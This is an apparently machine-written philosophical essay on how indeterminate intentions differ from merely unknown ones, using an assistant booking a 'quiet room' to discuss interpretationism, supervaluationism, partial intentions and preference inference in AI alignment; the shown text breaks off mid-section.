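# Acting on indeterminate rather than merely uncertain intentions

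## How does an indeterminate intention differ from an unknown one?

An intention is indeterminate when no fact about the person, even a hidden one, makes one account of what they intend right and the others wrong. An intention is merely uncertain when such a fact exists but somebody else does not know it. The two look alike from the outside, because in both cases a helper has a request and can see more than one way to carry it out. Philosophers have studied indeterminacy mainly through vague words such as "tall" and "rich", but also through promises, personal survival and choice. It also matters in practice, because people now give AI systems tasks in a sentence or two, and those systems have to act even when the request leaves something open. The *principal* is the person on whose behalf an assistant acts, and the *assistant* is the AI system or human that carries out the request.

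Nadia writes to her assistant: "Book me a quiet room for the conference." She could intend a room with little noise (reading S) or one with few people around (reading F). Many rooms are both, but none of the rooms free that week is. The assistant has four options, and the numbers measure how well each would serve Nadia under each reading.

| Option | Value on S (little noise) | Value on F (few people) |
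|---|---|---|
| Silent: a soundproof room in a crowded hotel | 10 | 0 |
| Secluded: an empty guesthouse beside a railway | 0 | 10 |
| Middling: a room that is tolerable on both counts | 7 | 7 |
| Booking nothing | −5 | −5 |

In one version of the story, Nadia has settled on S and told a colleague so, but the assistant has no record of the conversation. In the other version, she has never considered the difference. Nothing in her plans, habits or past choices favours either reading, because every room she has described as quiet had little noise and few people. If the assistant called her, her answer would depend on how it phrased the question. She would say she wants silence if it asked whether trains would bother her, and that she wants to get away from people if it asked whether she minds a packed lobby.

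The first version is an ordinary decision under risk, and the standard tool for it is expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the assistant thinks S and F equally likely, the sums are

Middling: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7; Silent: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5; Secluded: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5,

and Middling wins with 7 against 5. Better information can change the choice. Once the probability of S passes 0.7, Silent has the higher expected value, and if the colleague passes on what Nadia said, the assistant books Silent and she gets the full 10.

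In the second version the table is the same, but it is hard to say what the 0.5 would be a probability of, since Nadia hasn't settled on S. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) draws this contrast with a thought experiment. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine, and a person called Omega will walk out of it. A broker offers Alpha an investment that requires him to give up one last party and will make Omega rich. Investing is worth +100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he is not, while refusing is worth +10 if he is and −90 if he is not. One machine works by chance. Half the time Alpha comes through unharmed, and half the time it destroys him and builds somebody else. The expected values are then 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. The other machine, the Cabinet, changes its occupant just enough that it is indeterminate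 whether Omega is Alpha. The payoffs are the same, and Alpha may know where every particle will end up, yet there is "no recipe for aggregating" the payoffs in the two cases.

Expected value may still be useful to Nadia's assistant in the second version. Perhaps the assistant ought to treat the two readings as if they were equally likely. Some philosophers also think indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance (epistemicism, the view that the fact exists but nobody can find it out). But the odds now need a separate defence, which they didn't need when they represented a guess about something Nadia had told a colleague.

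### Readings, and what holds on all of them

Theories of intention usually start from the work of Michael Bratman, which Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) summarize in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems. In their summary, a person weighs desires against one another, while an intention settles what the person will do, resists reconsideration and constrains their further plans. Intentions are also partial, so a person can commit to an end and leave the details for later. There is therefore nothing odd or defective about Nadia in the second version, who intends to have a quiet room and has not decided anything more specific.

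A *reading* is a complete account of what the principal intends by a request, precise enough to give every option a value, as S and F do. AI researchers already use something similar. The prompt template in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has a language model list up to five interpretations of a question, each a "self-contained, precise reformulation" with its own answer. Such a list covers what the asker might mean, judging by the words and context. An *admissible* reading must fit all the facts about the principal, including those the assistant can't access, at least as well as any rival reading does. In the first version of Nadia's story, F belongs on the assistant's list but is not admissible, because she has settled on S. In the second version, both are admissible.

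An intention is uncertain when exactly one reading is admissible but the assistant does not know which, and indeterminate when several readings are admissible and no fact makes one of them the correct reading.

A claim about what the principal intends is *determinately* true if it is true on every admissible reading, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. Williams calls the admissible readings "sharpenings" and takes the idea from supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. On this definition, an intention can be indeterminate in some respects and determinate in others. In the second version, it is still determinate that Nadia wants a room, and that any of the three rooms serves her better than no booking, since 10, 7 and 0 are all greater than −5. But it is indeterminate whether Silent serves her better than Middling, because Silent scores 10 to Middling's 7 on S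 and 0 to Middling's 7 on F.

Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* points out that before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight. People compared things at the surface of the Earth, where the two go together almost perfectly, so little in their use of "heavier than" could have settled which relation they meant. Field argues that if an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than an object on Earth, there is no determinate fact about whether it is "heavier" in their sense. An object with both more mass and more weight than another, though, is determinately heavier. Similarly, Nadia learned "quiet" on rooms that had both little noise and few people, and the guesthouse beside the railway has only one of these features.

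### Wondering, and running out of things to find out

Suppose the assistant is a human being. If Nadia's intention is merely unknown, the assistant can wonder whether she meant noise, search her old messages, ask the colleague, and, after booking Silent, hope to have guessed right. All of this assumes that there is a fact about what she meant. If her intention is indeterminate, the assistant could have every message she ever wrote and a full record of her habits, and whether she meant noise or people would remain as open as before.

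In *Wondering about the Future*, Torre draws on Jane Friedman's work on inquiry to turn this into the norm that people ought not to wonder about a question they know has no true and complete answer. Friedman's example is the colour of Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari. Anyone who learns that Jefferson had no Ferrari should drop the inquiry, and even suspending judgment about the colour looks out of place. An assistant who somehow knew everything about the second version would be in the same position with the question of which reading Nadia had in mind.

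The norm is more contestable than the Ferrari example suggests. Torre uses it to argue that claims about tomorrow already have a truth value, because people properly wonder about tomorrow. Somebody who thinks the future is open could argue the other way. People properly wonder whether a given sodium-24 atom will decay in the next 24 hours, and nothing yet settles whether it will, so wondering does not need a settled fact. This seems less of a problem for the norm in Nadia's case. By tomorrow the atom will have decayed or not, and whoever wondered will have an answer, but no such answer is coming about what Nadia meant when she wrote. The assistant can still sensibly wonder what she would say to a particular question, or whether she'll like the room, but those questions are about Nadia at a later time.

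It is also unclear how much the norm explains. Field notes that people may call it misguided to speculate about the interior of a black hole because nobody could ever learn the details, even though there are facts about it. So "it makes no sense to wonder" can't by itself distinguish a missing fact from an inaccessible one. We could add that wondering makes no sense *because* there is nothing determinate to find, but then the explanation is circular. Field responds by describing how an idealized reasoner's degrees of belief would treat the two sorts of question differently. To tell Nadia's two versions apart, it is probably best to treat the pointlessness of wondering as a symptom of indeterminacy and to define indeterminacy by the admissible readings.

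The difference also shows in ordinary speech. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, considers Miguel, a borderline case of a tall man whose exact height everyone knows. "Miguel might be tall" sounds wrong, but "We could count Miguel as tall" sounds fine. If the question is instead whether Miguel is taller than a pole some way off, it sounds fine to say that he might be and strange to say that we could count him as taller. MacFarlane concludes that people facing a borderline case are undecided about what to do, not in doubt about a fact. Nadia's two versions follow the same pattern. "She might mean little noise" suits the first, and "we could take her to mean little noise" suits the second. This evidence is fairly modest, since it rests on how a handful of English sentences sound.

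### The promise to Mary

Two stories about a promise show the difference without appealing to wondering. The first comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, and Williams (2017) quotes it in *Indeterminate Oughts* to build the second. Assume a strict morality on which promises always bind. A party member is pretty sure, but far from certain, of having promised to vote for Mary as party president, and then learns that Fred's policies are much better. The member certainly indicated support for Mary at a lively party some time ago, but can't remember whether that amounted to a promise.

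In the second story, the member remembers the evening perfectly. The words were ambiguous, and the member was neither clearly too drunk to make a binding promise nor clearly sober enough. The member knows every relevant underlying fact, but together these facts "don't settle the matter of whether a promise was made."

A rule such as "vote for Mary if and only if you promised to" may be correct in both stories, but it doesn't help the member decide how to vote in either. A witness with a better memory would help in the first story, but in the second could only repeat what the member already knows. Williams leaves open whether the uncertainty in the second story is fundamentally different from everyday uncertainty, since an epistemicist would say that there either was or wasn't a promise and that nobody can tell which.

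The same problem affects a rule that many people would like AI systems to follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists the principal's expressed intentions among the things an AI system might align with, meaning that the system does what the principal intends it to do. This rule is sound, but it doesn't help Nadia's assistant in either version. In the first, the assistant can't find out what she intends, and in the second, she has no determinate intention. Gabriel mentions the second possibility in a footnote, citing Bratman to explain that since intentions are partial, an AI system working at speed could face choices on which they give only incomplete guidance.

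Whether a slurred sentence counts as a promise depends on a social practice, and it is easy to accept that a social practice has borderline cases. Some people accept this but still feel that a mind must contain a definite answer about what the person intends. Those who disagree often hold some form of interpretationism, the view that the best interpretation of a person determines what that person intends. Two interpretations could tie for best, which would leave the intention indeterminate.

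### Cases that look similar

Ambiguous words are the most common source of confusion. A sentence can often express several things, and the speaker's intention determines which one is meant. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example "Sita dropped the plate. It shattered", where "it" most naturally means the plate but could in principle refer to something else. In the first version of Nadia's message, her word likewise covers two things, but her intention covers only one. In the second version, her intention covers both. The eight words are identical in each version, so the assistant cannot tell from them alone which version it is in.

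An indeterminate intention also differs from indifference. Ram and colleagues sort the gaps in a request into three kinds. A detail is *underexpressed* when the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it. It is *underconstrained* when the user is indifferent and any reasonable choice will do, as with the floor Nadia's room is on. It is *indeterminate* when the user has no answer yet but would accept some alternatives and reject others on seeing them, forming the missing condition in the process. Nadia's intention in the second version is indeterminate, with 10 points at stake between the readings. Peet (2023) describes speakers who usually don't care which of several admissible interpretations a hearer adopts, which is closer to the case of the floor. Ram and colleagues found that underconstrained and indeterminate gaps together made up a large share in their 198 papers. However,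 they coded what each system's design presupposes about its users, so the finding does not show how often real users have unformed intentions.

A change of mind can also look like indeterminacy to someone who reads the messages in one sitting. If Nadia settles on little noise on Monday and on few people on Wednesday, her messages support both readings. But on Bratman's account an intention persists until the person carries it out or reconsiders it, so only the first reading is admissible on Monday and only the second on Wednesday. The assistant therefore needs to know the date. (While she is reconsidering, on Tuesday say, her intention may really be indeterminate.) The converse mistake is to treat her answer on the telephone, in the second version, as a correction of what she meant before. She had not settled that point before the question prompted her to form an intention, and a differently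 worded question would have prompted another.

Finally, there may be more than one principal. Suppose Nadia shares the room with a colleague, and she has settled on little noise while he has settled on few people. Each has a determinate intention, and the assistant may know both and still have to decide what is fair to the two of them. A group can also have an indeterminate intention. Peet argues that when a collective makes an assertion, its intentions often fail to fix what the context-sensitive words stand for. If a conference committee votes to ask for "quiet rooms" without any member having said what that means, its intention is indeterminate, like Nadia's before she settled on a meaning, even if no members disagree.

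## Why might there be no fact about what someone intends?

Whether an intention can be indeterminate depends on what makes it true that a person intends one thing and not another. If an intention is an inner record with a definite content, there is a fact about what the person intends, and other people only have to find it. According to interpretationism, a person has whatever intentions the best interpretation of them attributes to them. Two interpretations that attribute different intentions might tie for best, and then there may be no fact about which intention the person has. People also leave their plans unfinished, and they want things that they have no settled way of trading off against each other. Either of these could make an intention indeterminate even if interpretationism is false.

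### From physical facts to intentions

Byrne's *Interpretivism* introduces the view with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human who can discover exactly what a person believes and desires. Byrne attributes to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson the bold conjecture that there is no gap between this interpreter's best judgement and the truth.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts from every physical fact about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of each particle in his body, his physical history, and how he would have moved if things had gone differently. None of these facts is about a belief, a desire or a meaning. An interpreter who had them all would look for an assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings that fits them. Nobody will ever have them all, but Lewis's question about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings is "how do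 the facts determine these facts?", not how we could find them out.

The standards for a good fit come from common sense about people, and Lewis lists six. *Charity* requires the interpreter to give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, allowing for mistakes that his evidence and upbringing would explain. *Rationalization* requires that these beliefs and desires give Karl good reasons for what he does. *Truthfulness* requires the interpreter to treat Karl as someone who tries to shout "lion" only when there is a lion, and who expects the same of others. The remaining three mainly concern language. The rules that give Karl's sentences their meanings should be finite and fairly simple, what Karl says should normally show what he believes, and his beliefs should be the same whether we report them in his language or in ours.

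Williams gives rationality a larger role. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), a summary of the 2020 book of the same name, Williams holds that the correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the person most rational. Pautz's review of the book, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the idea with Sally, an early human without language. An enemy throws a rock at her and she jumps aside. The obvious interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and doesn't want it to hit her. A perverse one is that she believes it is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that jumping aside will magically turn it round. Her jump makes sense on either interpretation, so consistency alone doesn't settle which is correct. Williams therefore also considers whether a person has good reasons for their beliefs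 and desires. Sally saw the rock approaching, and she has no reason to want it to hit her.

We can apply the same procedure to Nadia's message, in the version where she has never considered the difference between noise and people. The interpretation that she wants a loud room and thinks "quiet" means loud fails because it conflicts with every room she has ever called quiet. On both reading S (little noise) and reading F (few people), she has a sensible desire, a good reason for sending the message, and a normal grasp of English. Her dispositions on the telephone don't decide between them, since she would give an S-answer to one question and an F-answer to another. If nothing else in her life bears on the matter, the two interpretations score the same, and according to interpretationism, no further fact makes one of them correct.

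Facts about other people may matter too. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits to stating the problem too individualistically, as if Karl, the person being interpreted, were the only one of his kind. Suppose Nadia asks for a quiet room without having thought about noise, but most people who ask for one care about noise. This might settle what her words conventionally mean, but it is a weaker reason to think that she intended a room with little noise.

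### How many interpretations could tie?

The argument that ties are common goes back to W. V. Quine, who asked how a translator could learn an unknown language. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) supposes that two theories of physics, A and B, contradict each other but fit every possible observation. The translator meets a foreign physicist and can match up their observation reports, the things people say when a rabbit runs past. But these matches don't settle how to translate the physicist's theory, just as the observations don't settle the choice between A and B. If A and B are about equally easy to attribute to the physicist, a new experiment won't help, because both theories predict the same result. Questions won't help either, because the translator can read the answers in both ways. The choice would depend on which system of translation the translator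 found first.

Quine insists that the indeterminacy of translation is worse than the usual trouble of having several theories for one body of evidence. Even after accepting theory A as the truth about physics, a translator can still translate the foreigner as believing A or as believing B. Quine says the problem is "not one of hidden facts", and he doubts that the question of which theory the foreigner really believes has any significance. He concedes that the argument applies only where a reader already accepts that rival theories can fit the same evidence. Someone who accepts this only for the most speculative physics need only accept indeterminacy about speculative physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports a more basic objection from Robert Kirk. Matching observation sentences leaves translation indeterminate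 only if these matches are all the facts there are about translation, which is more or less what Quine set out to show.

Davidson took up the problem and found it less alarming. Suppose somebody applies the word "blue" to emeralds. An interpreter can decide that the speaker means green by "blue" and truly believes that emeralds are green, or that the speaker means blue and falsely believes that emeralds are blue. Davidson holds that nothing in the world makes either choice the right one, and that the interpreter only has to apply the chosen interpretation consistently. He compares the two interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

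The comparison doesn't fit Nadia, because converting Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes which of two days was warmer, but moving from S to F changes whether Silent is better than Middling. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, also rejects the comparison. In the story he offers instead, Brown and Jones each have a workable account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, and each person treats their own failed predictions as noise. Sometimes Brown predicts better and sometimes Jones does, and neither can find a pattern in the misses that would improve their account. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argues that even if she does, this need not show that Brown's account was the true one, because Jones may write off this miss as fairly as Brown wrote off a wrong guess about whether Ella would order steak or lobster.

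Dennett grants that events in the last moments before the act would favour Brown, but sees them as physical details that both interpreters had chosen to ignore. This is the weakest part of the argument for anyone who starts from Lewis's view, because Lewis's interpreter has all the physical details. If they favour Brown, there is no tie. Ella's story shows that two good summaries of a person can disagree, but it is harder to believe that two interpretations could disagree and fit all the facts equally well.

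Lewis accepts ties when no assignment meets all the constraints perfectly and different ways of balancing them give different results, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But if anyone proved that two quite different assignments could satisfy every constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that a constraint was missing. He calls this a credo and doesn't argue for it at length. Nadia's case is a tie of the kind Lewis accepts, because neither reading is perfect. Reading S fits poorly with what she would say about a packed lobby, and reading F with what she would say about trains.

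There are reasons to think that two very different overall interpretations of a person rarely fit equally well. In a passage that New Savanna (2018) quotes, Dennett calls the appearance of equally good rival interpretations most improbable. Claude Shannon's work on ciphers supports this. If the key is much shorter than the message, it is extremely unlikely that two different decipherings will both make sense, and interpreting a human life is like deciphering a very long message. McCarthy argues that a fairly modest set of extra principles would resolve the indeterminacies that naturally arise, and *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree, probably not a high one. Williams, however, told Imperfect Cognitions, in *the nature of representation interview* (2015), that an interpretation can be "wild and crazy" and still make sense of a person's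 actions in light of the evidence.

There might be no fact about what Nadia intends even though neither account of her is far-fetched. The two accounts agree on everything except one message about one room, and they fit her equally well if nothing in her life bears on that difference. A long life rules out most strange accounts of a whole person, but it can easily contain nothing that settles whether she meant noise or people.

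### Unfinished plans and values without an exchange rate

Michael Bratman's point that intentions are partial explains indeterminacy more simply, without a theory of interpretation. Nadia's intention to have a quiet room is enough for her to stop looking for other places to stay and start planning her evenings. It leaves open whether the room should be away from noise or away from people, because she has not planned that far.

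Nadia's intention may be less specific than either S or F, rather than being one of the two with no fact about which. S and F would then be two ways of completing it. Schwarz makes a similar point about language in *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*. Many precise languages fit the way English speakers use their words, but saying that it is indeterminate which of these we speak misses the fact that English is not a precise language. The difference matters little for the assistant, since it needs a value for each room and her intention does not supply one on either view.

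A person's values can also fail to settle what she intends, even after she has thought hard about her request. Suppose Nadia has considered the difference between little noise and few people and wants both, but has no view about how much noise she would accept to have fewer guests around. If she were indifferent between Silent and Secluded, a free breakfast at one of them would decide the matter. If she is still torn after the offer, she neither prefers one nor finds them equal.

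The numbers show what this does to the choice. Let *w* be the weight she gives to little noise and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to few people. Then

Silent = 10*w*; Secluded = 10(1 − *w*); Middling = 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7.

Silent is best if *w* is above 0.7, Secluded is best if it is below 0.3, and Middling is best in between. If everything about Nadia fits any weight from 0.2 to 0.8 equally well, every one of these weights is an admissible reading, and each of the three rooms is best on some of them. The arithmetic is the same as for the probability of S, but *w* measures how much she cares about something, so no message to a colleague could reveal it. (An epistemicist would say that *w* has an exact value which nobody can find out.)

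Unfinished plans and desires with no fixed trade-off between them would still be sources of indeterminacy if interpretationism were false. Someone who thinks that intentions are inner records can accept that a record specifies only "quiet room", or that a person desires both silence and solitude but nothing settles how the two compare. Ties between whole interpretations are a much less secure source, because on that view the inner record would usually break them.

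### What behaviour cannot settle

AI researchers ran into a related problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a person wants from how they behave. It represents what the person wants as a *reward function*, a numerical score for each thing they might do. Most methods assume that the person pursues their own goals well, apart from some random error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into action and contains all the person's good sense and biases. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

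Suppose that Nadia goes to the booking desk herself and takes Silent. At least four pairs produce that choice.

| What she values | How she chooses | Silent | Secluded | Middling | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise | Takes the best option | 10 | 0 | 7 | −5 |
| The reverse of little noise | Takes the worst option | −10 | 0 | −7 | 5 |
| Few people | Always mistakes Silent for the emptiest | 0 | 10 | 7 | −5 |
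| Nothing at all | Takes Silent whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Watching the person for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the problem remains because each planner can match all of that behaviour. The observer could do serious harm, since for any policy it adopts on the person's behalf, there is a reward function on which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

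The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The pair in the last row is very short once we know what Nadia does, since it only repeats her behaviour and adds a zero. The reversed pair is about as long as the first one, because it only adds two minus signs. A pair that describes a real human being is long, because it has to specify exactly how biased the person is and about what. A preference for short programs can therefore favour the absurd explanations. The result depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

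This shows that behaviour *underdetermines* preferences, meaning that the same behaviour fits several possible sets of preferences. It doesn't yet show that preferences are indeterminate. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a true reward function which the observer can't identify. They also restrict the observer to behaviour, whereas Lewis's interpreter knows what every particle in Nadia's brain is doing. It is hard to believe that a brain that avoids noise would look the same inside as one that seeks noise and always blunders.

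Armstrong and Mindermann's own solution resembles charity. People constantly judge what others want and how foolishly others are acting. These judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. If such assumptions are useful guesses about a fact inside Nadia, then a remaining tie between S and F reflects our ignorance of that fact. If interpretationists are right that standards like these are part of what it is to want something, then any tie that remains after applying them to all the facts is indeterminacy.

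Later work has mostly treated the problem as one of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a first attempt to learn the planner as well, which starts with a model of a nearly rational person and adjusts it until it fits the person's systematic mistakes. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a critique of the aim of aligning AI systems with human intentions, Großmann (2026) repeats that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people intend. Großmann also describes a proposal that AI systems should follow how a person reasons and weighs things as well as what the person chooses. Following Nadia's reasoning would help with the rows of the table where she blunders, but not much where she has not reasoned about noise and people.

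### Preferences that form while someone asks

Psychologists and economists have looked for direct evidence that people sometimes have no preference until a question prompts one. In probably the best-known experiment, published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. They then named the highest price they would pay, and a random procedure turned some of these prices into real purchases. The digits are irrelevant to a keyboard's value, but students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered $56 for it on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the products, students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107%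 more than the rest.

Nearly all the students still offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one, whatever their digits. The experiment suggests that they had a definite ranking of similar goods but no definite price for any of them. If so, a preference can be determinate in one respect and indeterminate in another, as Nadia's intention is.

The size of the effect is in doubt. In a 2012 paper, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods and found only very weak effects, and they found none when they asked people to price simple lotteries. These results weaken any argument from the original numbers to the claim that people have no real valuations.

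Surveys give steadier evidence. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to report as they saw fit. About 37% said yes when this question came first, and about 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether Russia should let American reporters in. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the test in 1980 and again found a gap, about 55% against 75%. But respondents may have had a settled belief in treating both sides alike, and the earlier question may have reminded them of it. If so, the order of the questions affected which of their existing views they applied, and there was a fact about what they would endorse after considering both questions.

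The experiments make it plausible that some people, like Nadia, give varying answers because they have no stable preference, but they don't establish indeterminacy by themselves. An answer that shifts with the wording might also come from a person with a definite preference that the wording distorts, as we would expect from the pairs in the table. A further question is whether Nadia's answer on the telephone reveals an intention or creates one.

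### Intentions as inner states

The main opponents of interpretationism, of whom Jerry Fodor is the usual example, hold that beliefs and intentions are real states in the head with contents of their own. As Dennett describes the view, beliefs are things in the head "just like cells and blood vessels and viruses", and the brain stores them as formulas in a language of thought. On this view, if Nadia's brain contains the formula for a room with little noise, she intends S, and an interpreter who says she intends F is wrong even if F explains everything she ever does.

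People's knowledge of their own minds seems to support this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock object to Quine that if interpretation leaves everyone's meaning open, then speakers don't know what they themselves mean, which is very hard to believe. This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* meaning is indeterminate, but a weaker one in Nadia's case, since she would readily admit that she had never thought about the difference.

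Inner formulas may not settle what someone intends either. Suppose the formula in Nadia's head is just "quiet room". On Fodor's account, the symbol for "quiet" gets its content from the way it depends on things in the world. Every quiet room she has dealt with had little noise and few people, so it is not obvious that those dependencies favour S over F. The earlier example of mass and weight shows the same difficulty for a word, and the difficulty remains when the word is an inner symbol.

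Interpretationists can also give inner states a role. Pautz describes Blockhead, a robot that behaves exactly like a human being but looks up each response in an enormous table. Most people don't want to credit it with beliefs, so Williams assigns contents to a person's repeatable internal states, based on the part each state plays in the person's life, rather than directly to the person. Pautz objects that this can produce beliefs that nothing in the person's behaviour reflects. If the state that normally goes with seeing a lion occurs once by accident while Sally is reaching for a pebble, the theory implies that she briefly and secretly believes there is a lion. Interpretationists would face a similar choice about Nadia if a state that used to go with wanting solitude happened to flicker as she typed.

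In Williams's theory, interpretation doesn't settle the content of every state. The states that directly control movement get their content from biological function, so the state that moves Nadia's finger to the send button represents that movement because its function is to produce it. Her plan to have a quiet room probably belongs with her beliefs and desires, whose content interpretation has to settle. Pautz suggests that conscious experience can also help. If pain and pleasure give people reasons to want things, then how noise and crowds feel to Nadia would be evidence about which desires are reasonable for her. That evidence breaks the tie only if either noise or crowds bother her more than the other.

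Lewis later responded to indeterminacy by adding a constraint, based on the view that some properties mark real similarities between things and others are artificial. The standard example of an artificial property is "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Anyone who has seen only green emeralds has evidence that fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* explains that Lewis's principles of charity favour the more natural content, so people count as believing that emeralds are green. This works well against perverse interpretations, and it probably breaks most of the ties that worried Quine's readers.

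In Nadia's case, the constraint has either no effect or a strange one. Little noise and few people are both ordinary features. Loudness may be slightly more natural because it is closer to what physics measures, in which case the constraint would favour S. But it would be odd to tell Nadia that she had intended silence all along because sound pressure is a more natural quantity than the number of guests. A defender of Lewis could accept this result, or say that small differences in naturalness don't count, which would restore the tie.

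### Do people have long-term intentions?

AI alignment researchers have recently argued over whether there are any long-term intentions for an AI system to follow. Sceptics say that a person, and even more so a company, has many conflicting drives and no unified intent. They argue that a system trying to follow such an intent would have to resolve so many trade-offs that it would end up acting on the values people would endorse after long reflection, which is a much more ambitious aim. Some defenders of intent-following concede most of this about the long term. They propose that the system should carry out a person's present instructions as the person meant them, and follow longer-term intentions only where someone has formed them.

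Sceptics reply that the problem also arises for short-term intentions, since any instruction leaves open how much, how far and at what cost. Nadia's eight-word message supports them. But it doesn't follow that people lack long-term intentions. On Bratman's account, somebody who has decided to become a doctor and turns down other work because of it has a long-term intention, even if she hasn't chosen a specialty or a city. Her intentions for next week are usually more detailed than her intentions for ten years' time, so more claims about next week will be determinate. This difference of degree gives no reason to draw a line at a particular date.

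Hindsight makes intentions look more definite than they were. Großmann points out that "intention" can mean an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, which makes intentions easy to reconstruct after the event. If the assistant books Secluded and the trains keep Nadia awake, she may sincerely say that she had always meant a room with little noise. Großmann wants to judge AI systems by intentions fixed before the outcome, which protects the assistant from that complaint. But both S and F were admissible before the outcome, so the assistant could not have used this standard to decide which room to book.

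## What does a request settle when several readings fit?

If reading S (little noise) and reading F (few people) are both admissible, Nadia's assistant can't tell from her intention whether to book Silent or Secluded, but it can tell much else. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition of vagueness fits her message well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports that Peirce called a statement vague when there are situations the speaker might have counted as allowed or as excluded, and the doubt comes from the speaker's own unsettled habits of language, not from an interpreter's ignorance. Nadia's habits with the word "quiet" exclude a dormitory over a nightclub but leave rooms like Silent and Secluded open.

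### Truth on every reading

Supervaluationism is a theory of which statements are true in a situation like this. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) recommends Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) as an early and thorough account of it. Fine stipulates that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and leaves the other cases undefined, so no research could show whether 14 is nice. We could complete the definition by counting 14 as nice or as not nice, and either choice would be consistent with what Fine stipulated.

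Fine's rule is that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, and false if it is false on every one. Fine writes that truth "is secured if it does not turn upon what one means." For example, it is determinately true that Nadia wants the room for the nights of the conference and that the dormitory over the nightclub would not satisfy her request. "Nadia wants little noise", taken as a claim about which kind of quiet she is asking for, is true on S and false on F, so it is indeterminate.

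Fine objects to adding a third truth value, "indeterminate", and working out the value of a longer sentence from the values of its parts. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indeterminate. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, but "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indeterminate, because it only repeats an indeterminate claim. Two indeterminate parts therefore sometimes make a false sentence and sometimes an indeterminate one, and no truth table for "and" can give both results.

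The same happens with Nadia. It is indeterminate whether Silent has the kind of quiet she wants, and indeterminate whether Secluded does. But "Silent and Secluded each have the kind of quiet she wants" is false on both readings, since only Silent has it on S and only Secluded has it on F. An assistant that assessed each room separately and gave it the benefit of the doubt could end up believing this sentence.

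Fine calls these links *penumbral connections*, after the shadowy region where a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to. They also hold between applications of a single word: if a man with some hair counts as bald, so does a man with less. In Nadia's case, any reading that counts a room at 40 decibels as quiet enough must also count an otherwise identical room at 35, and an account of her that breaks this link is not admissible.

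"Little noise" is itself vague. Suppose that a room at 20 decibels is clearly quiet enough for Nadia and one at 100 clearly isn't. The connections prevent the mistake of assuming that one extra decibel never makes the difference, which would imply, after 80 steps, that the second room is quiet enough too. According to Fine, that assumption is false because every admissible reading has a cut-off somewhere. No particular level is determinately the cut-off, since its place varies between readings.

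Many people find this hard to accept. If there is a level at which one decibel matters, they want to know which level it is. Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), a review of Rosanna Keefe's book defending supervaluationism, calls this the theory's most obvious difficulty. Keefe answers that the claim that there is such a level can be true even though it is not true of any particular level. Whether or not that answer convinces us, an assistant that keeps accepting hotels one decibel louder than the last needs a reason to stop, and the theory supplies one.

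### One kind or the other

Keefe's answer depends on a difference of scope. Let N be "Nadia wants little noise" and P be "Nadia wants few people", and let Det mean "it is determinate that". Then

Det(N or P) is true, but (Det N) or (Det P) is false.

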